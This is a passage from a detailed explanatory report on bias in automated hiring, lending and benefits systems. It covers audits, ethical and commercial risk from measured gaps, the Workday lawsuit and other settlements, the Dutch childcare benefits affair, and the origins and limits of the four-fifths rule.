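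Auditors also described trouble getting data from vendors, who cited trade secrets and confidentiality agreements. Some clients shared little until the first results suggested a problem, then gave the auditor everything. One auditor said an auditor acting in bad faith could "very easily pick rows that would give stellar results". Others reported that auditors still guessed applicants' race or sex from their names, despite the ban. One client with no data on gender had assumed an even split because the national population is about half male and half female.

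An employer may have good financial reasons not to audit a system for bias. The maximum penalty under Local Law 144 is $1,500 a day for each violation, or $547,500 a year for one continuing violation. A discrimination lawsuit can cost far more, and a published ratio of 0.77 could help somebody bring one. *Null Compliance* suggests that lawyers may therefore advise some employers that ignoring the law is safer than obeying it. No federal agency has promised to protect employers who publish their audit results.

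DLA Piper recommends having outside lawyers conduct a "privileged" review, which an opponent in a lawsuit usually can't demand to see. This can let an employer find and fix a problem before publishing anything. But privilege generally protects communications with lawyers rather than the underlying facts, so a claimant could still obtain the 1,000 decisions and calculate the ratio. Failing to test for bias is also a poor defence to a disparate-impact claim, because the claimant doesn't have to prove intent. A privileged review helps applicants only if the employer acts on it.

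Many interviewees still liked the law's purpose. One called the law "the first pancake", which usually comes out badly but has to be made before the others. Another said that audits had led clients to document their AI systems and discuss them with more of their staff. These are modest benefits, and none of the studies shows whether the law has reduced discrimination.

### General-purpose models

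A general-purpose model has no single group of applicants and no cut-off, so an auditor can't calculate one impact ratio for it. Raman and colleagues, who discussed Klarna's customer assistant, recommend that developers disclose who they supply and study how their design choices affect fairness. They also recommend that deployers disclose more about their users and evaluate systems in the settings where they use them.

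Disclosure would be most useful to the hypothetical employer if it helped the auditor decide what to test. If the developer disclosed that it had tested for racial bias only with short English prompts, the auditor would know to test the model with the employer's full instructions and with applications from people who write English as a second language. If the developer also announced changes to the model, the employer would know when last year's audit no longer described the tool it was using.

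Outside evaluations can also help many deployers at once. Karvonen and Marks ran their résumé experiment without any employer's cooperation, and the results give every employer with a similar tool a reason to test the complete prompt it uses.

Some harms don't appear in hiring audits. *A Crowd-Audited Atlas of Implicit Bias in LLM-Powered Agents* (2026) points out that prominent audits concentrate on high-stakes decisions such as hiring and child protection, while AI systems can also stereotype people in ordinary interactions. The study sampled everyday activities to look for disparities, then examined whether the size of a disparity matched how much people cared about it. A company with a customer chatbot could do something similar by asking people from different groups to use it for ordinary tasks and report what bothered them. These reports wouldn't reliably measure how often bias occurs,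 but they could reveal a problem that nobody had thought to include in the audit criteria.

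## Ethical risk and how to trace it from a measured gap

A test or audit can measure a gap without showing how much it hurts anyone. Ethical risk is how likely a system is to harm or wrong the people it affects, and how severely. People are harmed when they end up worse off, for example because they miss out on a job interview, and wronged when someone treats them unjustly, even if they lose nothing.

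Suppose the hypothetical employer's tool deducts two points from every application with a name typical of group B. An applicant who is far above the cut-off still advances, so the deduction doesn't leave her worse off, but the employer has treated her unjustly. An applicant who loses an interview to somebody better qualified is worse off, but nobody has wronged him. *Good intentions, unintended consequences* (2024), a study of forecasting, defines harm as unjustly or wrongly setting back somebody's interests. This definition requires both a wrong and a setback, so an employer that looked only for harm in this sense would overlook the first applicant.

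Philosophers disagree about what makes discrimination wrong. *The Theory of Artificial Immutability* (2022) surveys several answers. Alexander holds that discrimination is wrong when it involves seeing another person as having less moral worth. Software presumably doesn't see anyone that way, so on this view any wrong would have to come from the people who chose or kept the tool. Hellman argues that discrimination is wrong when someone with power demeans another person, whatever that person feels about it. On her view, a chatbot's stereotyped reply could wrong a customer even if the customer found it funny.

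*Shortcomings of Counterfactual Fairness and a Proposed Modification* (2020) follows Eidelson's view that discrimination is wrong when it fails to respect someone's standing as a person. Refusing a driving licence to somebody who can't see well enough to drive treats them differently because of a disability, but it isn't wrong. An employer that knows its tool penalises applicants for their names and does nothing about it probably fails Eidelson's test, even if it bears nobody ill will.

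### From a gap to its consequences

To trace harm, the employer follows the gap to the decisions it changes, and then to what those decisions do to people. It needs to ask:

- How much does each person lose?
- How many people lose it?
- Can anyone undo the loss?
- Were these people already at a disadvantage?
- Can they find out what happened and get it put right?

The hypothetical employer's gap is 7 percentage points. With equal selection rates, 28 more people from group B would have advanced. If the recruiter rereads the rejected applications and advances 10 of those people, the other 18 are still rejected.

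Without any rescue, and if every advanced applicant is equally likely to get the one job, someone in group B has a 34% chance of filling it (92 of 272) instead of 40% (120 of 300). Over 100 such vacancies, about six jobs would go to people in group A instead of group B. Total employment doesn't change, so the ethical question is who bears the loss and why.

The 28 people don't all have the same complaint. If the matched-input test result holds for them, about 8 lost their places because of their names, which is the clearest wrong. Others may have lacked experience that the job needs.

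### The same 28 people elsewhere

A lender, a hospital or a company with a chatbot could find exactly the same gap among 1,000 people.

| What the 28 people lose | How bad it is | Whether anyone can undo it | Chance of redress |
|---|---|---|---|
| A job interview | A chance at one job, which matters more after months out of work | Often, by applying elsewhere | Low, because applicants seldom learn why they failed |
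| A loan | Anything from a delayed purchase to a failed business | Partly, if another lender agrees in time | Better where the lender has to give reasons |
| A hospital bed | Longer illness, disability or death | Sometimes not at all | Money may come later, but it can't restore health |
| A well-written reply | A few wasted minutes, a missed refund or an insult | Usually, by asking again | Low, because customers don't see the better replies that others get |

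The effects of closing the gap would also differ between systems. A chatbot can give everyone a good reply. A full hospital can admit 28 more people from group B only by turning away 28 others, which helps only if those others need the beds less. If a lender approved the 28 borrowers, some might default and end up worse off than if they had been refused.

The harm a decision does depends partly on how disadvantaged the person already is. A refused loan does more damage to someone with no savings, and the resulting money trouble can count against them the next time they apply. *Sociotechnical Harms of Algorithmic Systems* (2022), a review of research on such harms, describes similar feedback loops between existing inequality and algorithms.

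### One system, many employers

A gap that looks small at one employer can matter much more if many employers use the same system, which researchers call algorithmic monoculture. It can lead to outcome homogenisation, in which every employer rejects the same people. *Algorithmic Pluralism* (2023) cites Creel and Hellman's argument that such exclusion is unfair even if the system is accurate overall.

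Suppose the 160 qualified applicants from group B apply to five employers, each of which advances 44% of them. If the employers' tools make mistakes independently, about 9 applicants are rejected by all five. If all five employers use the same tool in the same way, 90 are. Sharing a tool also hurts qualified applicants from group A, who advance 50% of the time, but the gap between the groups' shares of applicants rejected everywhere grows from about 2.5 percentage points to 6.

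*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) examined 4.2 million real applications to 156 employers from 2018 to 2022. All the employers used pymetrics, a vendor that has applicants play online games and recommends those whose play resembles that of the employer's current staff. Across all jobs, pymetrics recommended 52.5% of Black applicants and 58.3% of White applicants, a ratio of 0.90. But when the researchers tested each job separately, 10.6% of jobs had a statistically significant gap that put Black applicants below the four-fifths threshold. These jobs received about a quarter of all applications from Black people. If pymetrics had recommended every racial group at the highest group's rate in the jobs with such gaps, it would have recommended another 11,513 applications from Black people and 29,320 from Asian people.

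The same people were also rejected repeatedly. Of those who applied for four jobs, 10% were not recommended for any of them. If each job had independently rejected the average 42% of applicants, only about 3% would have been rejected for all four. The researchers' own comparison, which allows for differences between jobs, also found more repeated rejection than chance would produce. One likely reason is that pymetrics reused an applicant's game results for up to 330 days, so a single bad session could count against someone at several employers.

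Some of these people may have been poorly suited to the jobs they chose. But when the researchers had pymetrics score 939 applicants with 495 of its models, at least 52 models recommended each person. Bommasani and colleagues also point to an experiment with 83,000 fictitious applications to large American companies, in which repeated failure was about as common as chance predicts. This is weaker evidence that sharing vendors causes repeated failure than it seems, because the fictitious applicants were about equally appealing. Real applicants differ more, so some would fail repeatedly even if employers decided independently.

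Using different language models may not solve the problem. Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona (2026), in *Monocultural Biases*, had ten open models choose between pairs of invented candidates in 76 occupations. They counted a candidate as excluded if at least nine models usually preferred the rival. The raw models excluded 5.6% of candidates, and the same models excluded 17.3% after the further training that turns a raw model into a usable assistant. Most of the increase came from closer agreement about qualifications, which is partly an improvement. But the trained models excluded 20.1% of older candidates and 14.5% of younger ones. Qualifications can't explain this difference, because the researchers varied age on otherwise identical profiles. The profiles were much less detailed than real résumés, so the rates may not carry over to actual hiring.

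In *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, Hedden and Raghavan (2026) think that the worry about exclusion is mostly mistaken. With 90 jobs and 100 candidates, 10 people will go without a job whether or not employers share an algorithm. An employer whose first choice has taken another job moves to the next person on the list, so rejection by one employer doesn't mean rejection by all. Hedden and Raghavan add that a single shared algorithm may make discrimination easier to detect and remove.

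This is a good answer to the claim that monoculture leaves more people out of work, but a weaker answer to the concern that it keeps the same people out of work for longer. A shared tool that ranks the same people last every year could keep them unemployed, while a variety of tools would spread the rejections across more people. Bommasani and colleagues cite research showing that long unemployment drains savings and damages health, so a year without work for one person is probably worse than a month without work for each of twelve people.

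### The Dutch childcare benefits affair

The Dutch government reimburses part of parents' childcare costs, up to 96% for those with low incomes. According to Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021), in 2013 the tax authorities began using a model that scored applications for the risk of inaccuracy. One of its inputs was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality, and people without it got higher scores. When an application scored high, the authorities suspended payments and sent the file to a civil servant, who couldn't see what had produced the score.

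An error as small as a missing signature could then lead the authorities to reclaim everything a family had received, which easily came to tens of thousands of euros. If a parent labelled a fraudster owed more than €3,000, the authorities automatically recorded deliberate intent or gross negligence, and the parent could no longer repay in instalments. Poorer families often owed more because they had received more. Some families lost their homes, and others suffered mental illness or divorce.

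Comparing selection rates would have revealed none of this. If a high score had led only to a phone call about the missing signature, the model would still have wronged parents without Dutch nationality, but it would have harmed them far less. Besides the model, Amnesty International blames harsh rules, officials who refused to explain their decisions, and pressure to recover enough money to pay for the fraud checks.

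Four advisory bodies warned in 2016 and 2017 that the benefits system could push people into serious financial trouble, but the affair became public only in 2018. The government resigned over it in January 2021. Parents had little chance of proving that the model was biased, because they could not find out how it worked or even what the authorities thought was wrong with their applications.

Redress has been slow too. Hart van Nederland's *Toeslagenherstel dreigt weer te vertragen, staatssecretaris grijpt opnieuw in* (2026) reports that one foundation was settling about 300 compensation claims a month in September 2026, but needed to settle at least 675 a month to meet the government's target for the end of 2027. In December the country's highest administrative court concluded that it couldn't set a realistic deadline for overdue decisions on actual losses, according to Raad van State's *Geen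 realistische beslistermijn vast te stellen bij besluiten Dienst Toeslagen* (2026).

Money can't reverse some of the losses. EenVandaag's *Woede bij ouders en kinderen toeslagenaffaire* (2026) describes two sisters from an affected family who had only recently returned from foster care. It reports that the authorities had promised to re-examine all the cases in which children had been taken from their homes, but would not do so for now.

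Even the number of victims is uncertain. Hart van Nederland's *Duizenden toeslagenouders kregen onterecht compensatie, hoeven niets terug te betalen* (2026), citing the newspaper NRC, reports that the finance ministry wrongly recognised at least 20,000 parents as victims and paid each of them €30,000 or more. This delayed help for the real victims. But a count of parents leaves out their children. Blik op nieuws' *Staat ook aansprakelijk voor schade die kinderen van specifieke toeslagenouder hebben geleden* reports that in November 2026 a court in The Hague held the State liable for damage to the children of one affected parent.

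### Which gaps people think matter

An organisation that finds several gaps has to decide which to investigate first. *A Crowd-Audited Atlas of Implicit Bias in LLM-Powered Agents*, from November 2026, tested whether the area of life or the size of the gap predicts which gaps people consider most important. The researchers had GPT-5.4 turn activities from an American time-use survey into situations with two reasonable options. The model then chose between them while playing characters of different races, gender identities or political views, with 20 characters in each group.

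The researchers kept 506 cases in which the groups' choices differed significantly. They had rewritten some situations up to three times in search of a difference, so the total doesn't show how common such bias is. They then asked 500 American adults which case in a pair deserved review first, collecting 8,010 choices on pairs drawn from 306 of the 506 cases. People ranked a case about socialising before a job interview highest and one about extending a child's bedtime reading lowest.

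The area of life, such as health or shopping, explained only 6.4% of the variation in priority. Larger gaps got higher priority only in cases about political views, where the correlation was weak (0.26). For race and gender identity, the correlation was close to zero. People gave higher priority to cases with higher stakes and to those in which every character in a group had made the same choice. So an employer can't assume that its largest gap is the one people most want it to fix, although these participants were judging simulated choices that had hurt nobody.

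### Who should rate severity

The atlas also gives reasons not to leave the ratings to the general public. When participants saw the same pair of cases, they agreed only 52.9% of the time, barely better than chance. Some accepted a bias because it matched a stereotype. In one case, female characters were more likely than male ones to set off a siren when a stranger came to the door. One participant objected that this made women look fearful, while another thought it was realistic.

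The people a system affects know best how a loss harms them, but a rejected applicant can't see how many others lost out. Managers can see how many people lost out, but they have an interest in low harm ratings. The employer could ask several people from group B, a careers adviser and a recruiter to rate the harm separately, then record their disagreements instead of averaging the ratings. The atlas similarly recommends including the communities that a case portrays and preserving dissenting views.

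Some people object to any such rating because it makes a moral choice look like a measurement. Suppose the raters give a poor reply 1 point, a lost interview 2 and a lost hospital bed 5, and the organisation multiplies each score by the number of people affected. Then 70 lost interviews count for as much as 28 lost beds, even if some of the patients die, and 100 poor replies count for more than 28 lost interviews. Both results come from how someone spaced the scale, not from any measurement.

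An organisation makes a moral choice whenever it fixes one gap before another, and a written rating at least lets other people see and dispute that choice. This works only if the organisation gives its reasons and avoids arithmetic that the scale can't support. It could use categories such as "minor", "serious" and "grave", and report the number of people in each. It should record wrongs separately from harms, because a system may mark applicants down for their names without harming them, and the wrong would then score zero however many people it affected.

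## Commercial risk and how to trace it from a measured gap

Commercial risk is the chance and size of a loss to the organisation that uses or sells a system. For every 1,000 applications the hypothetical employer's tool screens, 28 people from group B miss out. This costs the employer nothing unless it leads to something like a lawsuit or a good candidate going to a competitor. An impact ratio is a poor guide to commercial risk because the loss also depends on whether applicants know that software scored them, where they live and what the employer's contracts cover.

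### Routes from a gap to a loss

Lawsuits are the most obvious way a measured gap can lead to commercial loss. An applicant can sue alone, or lawyers can combine thousands of similar claims into one case. *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (Claims Journal, 2026) reports that employers' use of AI hiring tools has led to little litigation so far. Experts suggest that many applicants don't know when an employer uses one, and that suing over new technology is complicated.

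Regulators can act without waiting for an applicant to sue. They can also demand changes to the system as well as money.

The employer may also lose good applicants, even if nobody outside the organization hears about the gap. Customers who hear about it may leave.

Contracts and insurance affect who pays. A vendor may agree to cover its customers' legal costs, or it may limit its liability to a year's fees. Insurance against employment claims may pay part of a settlement, but the employer should check the policy's limit and whether it excludes decisions made with AI.

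Finally, switching off a tool costs money. The hypothetical employer's staff would need about 167 hours to read 1,000 applications, which at $40 an hour comes to about $6,700 for each vacancy.

### Mobley v. Workday

The most important American case about AI hiring tools is against Workday, a vendor of personnel software. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, sued the company in February 2023. He says he applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that used Workday's screening tools and was rejected every time. The radio station Dayton's BIN 1340 (2026) adds, in *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate*, that his résumé lists Morehouse College, which the plaintiffs say could have signalled his race. Karvonen and Marks used Morehouse as one of their signals and found that it affected language models' decisions, though in the candidates' favour.

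The court dismissed the original complaint in January 2024 but let Mobley amend it. That July, Judge Rita Lin dismissed his claims of intentional discrimination but let his disparate impact claims proceed. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*, she relied partly on the number of rejections and their timing. Some had arrived outside business hours and within an hour of his application, which made it plausible that software was rejecting him automatically.

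Lin also accepted that Workday could be liable as its customers' agent, because its tools allegedly rejected some candidates and recommended others, as an employer's own staff traditionally would. Lin set a limit on this, which Strydom (2026) explains in *The Workday Rulings So Far Point at the Employer's Own Settings*. If an employer uses a spreadsheet to filter out everyone over 40, the spreadsheet's maker isn't the employer's agent.

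In May 2025 Lin let the age claim proceed as a nationwide collective action, a lawsuit that people aged 40 and over could choose to join. Law and the Workplace's *AI Bias Lawsuit Against Workday Reaches Next Stage* (2025) describes a group believed to include millions of applicants. The collective covers people whom Workday's AI features scored, sorted, ranked or screened, but not those who failed only a rule the employer had chosen. The decision by the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California was preliminary, and Workday could gather evidence and then ask the court to split the collective into individual cases.

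The case produced several more rulings in 2026:

- **March:** Lin held that federal age discrimination law lets job applicants, and not just existing employees, bring disparate-impact claims. HR Dive (2026) notes that two federal appeals courts, the Seventh and Eleventh Circuits, have decided the opposite.
- **May:** A magistrate judge refused to make Workday hand over its bias-testing data. Maatman, Brown and Underwood, in *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing*, report that attorney-client privilege protected the data because Workday's lawyers had curated it to give legal advice.
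- **June:** Lin allowed claims under California's employment discrimination law, even for applicants who live and apply for jobs elsewhere, because Workday allegedly designs and runs its tools from its California headquarters.
- **July:** Lin refused to let Workday appeal immediately against the age ruling, according to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*.

The June ruling matters most to other vendors. Maatman, Brown and Underwood explain in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion* that under California law Workday is directly liable for what it does on an employer's behalf, whether or not the employer is also liable. Lin also allowed a claim that the tools screen people out by using signs of disability, such as medical leave. She dismissed a claim about Asian American applicants and struck out an argument that Workday was itself liable as an employer,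 because the plaintiffs didn't have permission to add either one.

In September 2026 the plaintiffs asked Lin to certify the case as a class action, which would cover everyone who fits the class description without requiring them to sign up. Workday opposed the motion on 10 November. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026), which summarises the court papers, reports that Workday also moved to decertify the age collective, which by then had more than 15,000 people. Lin will hear both motions on 9 March 2027.

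According to Bot Mutiny's summary, Workday argues that there is no evidence its AI scored most of those 15,000 people. Each customer decides whether to switch the features on, and recruiters decide whom to reject. The plaintiffs' expert did not analyse age because the data contained no ages, and gave no opinion on what caused the rejections. Workday adds that the plaintiffs describe the same outcomes at the 112 employers that had enabled a disputed feature and at nearly 500 that had not.

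This last comparison is weaker than it looks because people joined the lawsuit after employers had turned them down, so their experiences would look much the same whether or not the tools were biased. A better test would compare everyone who applied to each kind of employer, including those who got jobs. The lack of age data is a more serious problem for the plaintiffs, since nobody can calculate an impact ratio by age without that data.

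Workday denies the allegations and says its technology evaluates only job qualifications. After almost four years, no court has decided whether its tools discriminate.

The case affects employers even though they aren't defendants. CDF Labor Law (2026) reports that Workday's standard contract gives each customer ownership of its applicant data, which is one reason the court wouldn't make Workday produce it. The plaintiffs have therefore sent legal demands for records to other parties, some of whom told them to ask Workday. An employer also can't count on using its vendor's bias tests in its own defence, because the vendor may keep them privileged. In that situation, the hypothetical employer would have to rely on its own tests.

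### Three settlements

Organisations have already paid to settle claims over much simpler systems. The EEOC sued iTutorGroup, a company that hired tutors in the United States to teach English to students in China. It alleged that the company had programmed its application software to reject women aged 55 or older and men aged 60 or older, excluding more than 200 qualified people (EEOC, 2023). HR Dive reports that, according to the complaint, the software rejected one applicant at once, but the company offered her an interview when she reapplied about a day later with a more recent birth date and otherwise identical details.

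iTutorGroup denied the allegations but paid $365,000 to rejected applicants, or at most about $1,800 each. It also agreed to at least five years of monitoring. The alleged rule was disparate treatment, since it named sex and age outright, and a matched-input test would have found it in minutes.

SafeRent, which scores prospective tenants for landlords, settled a disparate-impact claim for $2.275 million in 2024. Cohen Milstein, a law firm that represented the renters, says the score ignored the value of housing vouchers, although public housing authorities directly pay landlords an average of more than 73% of a voucher holder's rent. The renters argued that this hurt Black and Hispanic applicants in particular.

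SafeRent argued that landlords made the final decision, according to ABC News' *Class action lawsuit on AI-related discrimination reaches final settlement*. The judge did not accept this as a reason to dismiss the case. In July 2023 the court held that federal housing discrimination law applied to the company, as NCLC's *Louis et al v. Saferent Solutions, LLC et al* reports.

SafeRent's $2.275 million settlement also took away part of its product, which may have been the larger loss. For five years, SafeRent must leave its score out of reports on voucher holders. Bloomberg Law's *SafeRent's $2.3 Million Deal in AI Screening Tool Suit Approved* (2024) adds that landlords who request a score must certify that the applicant doesn't currently have a voucher.

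*AG Campbell Announces $2.5 Million Settlement With Student Loan Lender* (Massachusetts Attorney General's Office, 2025) describes a case against Earnest, whose models helped decide who got a loan and at what price. One input was the average default rate at the applicant's college. The state alleged that this made the models more likely to penalise Black and Hispanic applicants than White ones, and that Earnest had never tested its models for disparate impact. A separate rule automatically refused some applicants because of their immigration status.

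Earnest paid the $2.5 million to the state. It also agreed to drop both rules, write new policies on AI and report regularly on its compliance.

These sums give a rough idea of what a case can cost, but they can't show how often such cases occur. Companies often settle privately, and many people with a good claim never learn that they have one.

### Which claims are still open

The federal government has largely stopped enforcing disparate-impact law. President Trump's Executive Order 14281 of April 2025 told agencies to give such cases low priority (Mills, 2026, *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims*). The EEOC had supported Mobley against Workday in 2024. In lending, the federal rule under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act stopped recognising disparate impact in July 2026.

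But an executive order can't repeal a statute, and private parties can still sue under most of the federal laws involved. Lin let the age claims against Workday proceed almost a year after the order.

| Decision | Can a private party bring a federal disparate-impact claim? |
|---|---|
| Hiring, by race or sex | Yes, under Title VII, the main employment discrimination law |
| Hiring, by age | Yes in the Mobley court, but not for applicants in the Seventh and Eleventh Circuits |
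| Hiring, by disability | Yes, under the Americans with Disabilities Act |
| Renting a home | Yes, under the Fair Housing Act |
| Borrowing | Not according to the federal credit rule, though mortgages also fall under the Fair Housing Act |

A borrower could still ask a court to reject the credit rule's reading of the statute, because judges no longer have to defer to an agency when a statute is unclear. Plaintiffs can still bring disparate treatment claims in every row.

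States can enforce their own laws, as Massachusetts did against Earnest. Frost Brown Todd's *Disparate Impact Discrimination in AI Underwriting Alleged Against Student Loan Company* presents that settlement as part of a wider pattern of state action as federal enforcement shrinks. Mills reports that since January 2026, Illinois has prohibited employers from using AI in ways that have a discriminatory effect. Since October, Connecticut employers have been unable to defend against a discrimination claim by saying an automated tool made the decision. The state's civil rights commission may consider bias testing but doesn't have to.

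California's employment regulations, in force since October 2025, also make bias testing or the lack of it relevant to a discrimination claim. They require employers to keep data from automated decisions for four years. Colorado replaced its AI Act in May 2026, before the original had taken effect, and the new law applies to decisions from January 2027.

These rules make privilege less attractive than it looks after the Workday ruling. An employer that runs every test through its lawyers can keep bad results from a claimant, but it can't show good results to Connecticut's commission without giving up some of that protection. It could instead have its lawyers review its legal position privately and keep its routine test results as ordinary business records, though a claimant may then see those results.

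The EU AI Act's duties for employers that use high-risk hiring tools start in December 2027. For large companies, the maximum fine for breaching them is €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Rejected applicants can already bring claims, because EU equality law prohibits indirect discrimination, the European counterpart of disparate impact.

### Customers and share prices

The Workday case has so far provided little evidence that news of a biased system drives customers away, as executives often fear. In its November 2026 filing, over three and a half years after Mobley sued, Workday said that more than 11,500 organisations used its software. That figure doesn't show how many employers chose a competitor or asked for a lower price because of the case.

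Share prices are also hard to interpret. An analyst could compare Workday's shares with those of similar companies in the days around each ruling, but earnings and investors' views about AI also move a software company's price, and a single case provides only a few dates. The announcements of the iTutorGroup and Earnest settlements contain no estimate of lost business or market value. There is little evidence either way, so any figure for lost customers is mostly a guess.

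### Expected loss for the hypothetical employer

The usual way to combine these routes is to multiply the chance of each event by its cost and add up the results:

expected loss = (p₁ × L₁) + (p₂ × L₂) + …

where p is the chance that an event happens in a given year and L is what it would cost.

The employer can estimate some of the costs from the measured gap. Suppose it fills ten vacancies a year, each with 1,000 applications like those in the example. For each vacancy, the tool advances 220 qualified people and misses 10 from group B who would have advanced at group A's rate. If the tool's mistakes are unrelated to how good these people are, the chance that the best of these 230 people is among the 10 missed is 10 in 230, or 4.3%. If hiring the second-best person instead costs the employer $5,000 to $20,000, the average loss is about $220 to $870 per vacancy, or $2,200 to $8,700 a year.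 This estimate is probably too high, since the best applicants are less likely to fall below the cut-off.

The employer can estimate the cost of a group lawsuit by adding lost pay and legal fees. If selection rates were equal, people from group B would get about six more of every 100 jobs, or about two more jobs over three years. Claimants who prove only disparate impact under Title VII can win lost pay but not punitive damages. A year's pay for two people at $45,000 each is $90,000, and the lawyers on both sides would probably cost several times that.

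The other way is to start from a real settlement. Over three years, 840 fewer people from group B would advance. At iTutorGroup's settlement rate of about $1,800 per person, the employer would pay about $1.5 million. That rate may be too high for this employer, because iTutorGroup allegedly used an explicit age rule to exclude people.

Every chance and cost in this table is hypothetical.

| Event | Chance in a year | Cost | Expected loss a year |
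|---|---|---|---|
| One applicant's claim | 1–5% | $30,000–$100,000 | $300–$5,000 |
| Group lawsuit | 0.2–1% | $500,000–$3 million | $1,000–$30,000 |
| Regulator's case | 0.2–1% | $200,000–$1 million | $400–$10,000 |
| Lost customers after publicity | 0.5–2% | $50,000–$500,000 | $250–$10,000 |
| Sudden withdrawal of the tool | 2–10% | $20,000–$67,000 | $400–$6,700 |
| Missed good applicants | Certain | $2,200–$8,700 | $2,200–$8,700 |
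| Total | | | $4,550–$70,400 |

The highest total is about 15 times the lowest, so quoting a midpoint would make the estimate look far more precise than it is. The table is more useful for showing where better information would help. The group lawsuit accounts for more than 40% of the highest total, so the employer should ask a lawyer about that row before working on the others. An insurer's quote is another useful check, because insurers see claims from many employers.

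### Why the average misleads

If all the highest figures in the table are right, the employer loses an average of $70,400 a year, but it will hardly ever lose close to that amount in any one year. Assuming the events are independent, there is an 82% chance that none of the first five happens in a given year, and the employer then loses only the $8,700 from missed applicants. In a year with a group lawsuit, it loses more than $3 million.

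The events probably aren't independent, since a lawsuit can also bring publicity, attract a regulator and force the employer to withdraw the tool. This doesn't change the average loss, but it makes losses in the worst years larger.

The average also doesn't account for how much the employer can afford to lose. A guaranteed cost of $30,000 a year and a 1% annual chance of losing $3 million have the same expected loss. A firm with $1 million in reserves can pay the first for decades, but the second could bankrupt it. With an insurance policy that pays up to $1 million, the firm would still owe $2 million.

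Experience is little help in estimating the risk of events this rare. If the chance of a group lawsuit is 1% a year, the employer has a 90% chance of going ten years without one, compared with 98% if the yearly chance is 0.2%. An employer that has gone ten years without a lawsuit therefore can't tell which yearly figure is right, although one is five times the other.

An even rarer event can account for most of the expected loss. Adding a 0.1% annual chance of a $50 million loss would raise the expected loss by $50,000 a year, and nobody could say with confidence whether the true chance was 0.1% or 0.01%. Vendors are more exposed to such losses than employers, because a fault in one product can affect thousands of customers at once. According to the plaintiffs in the Workday case, employers received more than 356 million applications through Workday's recruiting software in 2024.

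Besides the average, the employer should therefore report at least the largest loss it considers plausible and the chance of a loss it could not survive.

### Where commercial and ethical risk diverge

A system can do serious harm while posing little commercial risk to the organisation that uses it. Suppose a hiring tool marks down two 58-year-old applicants, one in San Francisco and one in Atlanta, for the same career gap. The applicant in Atlanta, which is in the Eleventh Circuit, can't bring a federal disparate-impact claim over age. Both applicants lose the same chance at a job, but the employer in Atlanta faces less legal risk. The change to the credit rule in July 2026 likewise immediately reduced lenders' legal risk but didn't make any loans fairer.

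Commercial risk is also low when the people harmed are few, poor or unaware of what happened. If a tool rejects everyone in a group of 11, the result may not be statistically significant and a lawyer may not think the case worth taking, but each person is harmed as much as they would be in a larger group.

Conversely, an organisation can face a large bill even if it did little or no wrong. Workday will have paid for years of litigation even if it wins. If a job really requires a skill that fewer people in group B have, an accurate tool can still produce a gap that leads to a lawsuit. An employer in New York City can owe up to $1,500 a day for failing to publish an audit of its tool, even if the tool is fair.

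Trying to help a disadvantaged group can be commercially risky, since applicants from group A could sue over a lower cut-off for group B.

The two risks can also lead to different decisions about the same repair. Suppose the vendor offers a version of the tool that recognises qualified people equally well in both groups. It costs an extra $15,000 a year and would reduce the employer's expected loss by $5,000, so on commercial grounds alone the employer should turn it down. But the new version would also advance about 100 more qualified people from group B each year, at a net cost of $100 each, and the expected-loss formula does not count what those people gain.

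## Numerical thresholds for an acceptable gap

Organisations cannot tell from the harm to applicants or the expected loss to the employer where a gap becomes too large, so many use a threshold set by someone else. The best known is the 0.80 of the four-fifths rule. The conclusion an organisation can draw when a gap crosses such a threshold depends on what the threshold was meant to trigger.

### What a threshold does

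| Kind of threshold | What happens when a gap crosses it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Inquiry | Somebody has to look for the cause | An insurer finds a gap in approvals and tests which data produced it |
| Justification | The organisation has to defend the practice or change it | A claimant proves a substantial gap, and the employer must show that the practice is related to the job |
| Ban | The organisation has to stop using the system | A company's own policy keeps any tool with a ratio below 0.70 out of use |

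Treating a threshold for inquiry as a ban can rule out an accurate tool. A tool that made no mistakes would have an impact ratio of 0.80 for the hypothetical employer. If 39% of group B were qualified instead of 40%, the ratio would be 0.78, and a ban on ratios below 0.80 would make the employer give up the tool. An inquiry would instead reveal the reason for the gap, which the employer could justify if the job really needs those qualifications.

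The opposite error is to treat a ratio of 0.81 as proof that a tool is fair. The threshold only determines when somebody must investigate, and a tool that marks people down for their names can still produce a gap too small to trigger an investigation.

### The four-fifths rule

California's employment agency published an 80% test in 1972. Several federal agencies adopted the federal version on 25 August 1978, in the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures. *Uniform Employee Selection Guidelines*, the agencies' questions and answers, lists the adopting agencies as the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal personnel office, the Justice and Treasury departments and the office that oversees federal contractors.

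The rule in the Code of Federal Regulations (2024) applies to "any race, sex, or ethnic group". If a group's selection rate is less than four-fifths (0.80) of the highest group's rate, the agencies will "generally" regard this as evidence of adverse impact, the guidelines' term for disparate impact. They will generally not regard a higher ratio as evidence. The rule doesn't mention age or disability, so an employer that applies the 0.80 threshold to older applicants is using it for a group the rule doesn't cover.

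Under the same paragraph, a smaller gap can still count as adverse impact if it is both statistically and practically significant, and a larger gap may not if it rests on small numbers. The agencies called the rule a "rule of thumb" for focusing on serious discrepancies, and said it did not settle whether an employer had broken the law.

Programmers adopted the number without much of this caution. IBM's AI Fairness 360, a free toolkit, reports the ratio of selection rates as "disparate impact", although a legal claim of that name also depends on whether the employer can justify the practice and whether a less discriminatory alternative exists. Aequitas, an audit toolkit from the University of Chicago, uses 0.80 as its default tolerance and applies it to error rates as well as selection rates.

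If the ratio between two groups' error rates must be at least 0.8, a small gap can fail while a much larger one passes. Suppose a bank wrongly flags 1% of honest customers in one group and 1.3% in another. The ratio is 0.77, so the bank fails, although the difference is only 3 extra customers in every 1,000 honest customers in the second group. If the rates were 40% and 49%, the ratio would be 0.82 and the bank would pass, although the difference would be 90 extra customers in every 1,000.

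### The Justice Department's opinion and the EEOC's vote

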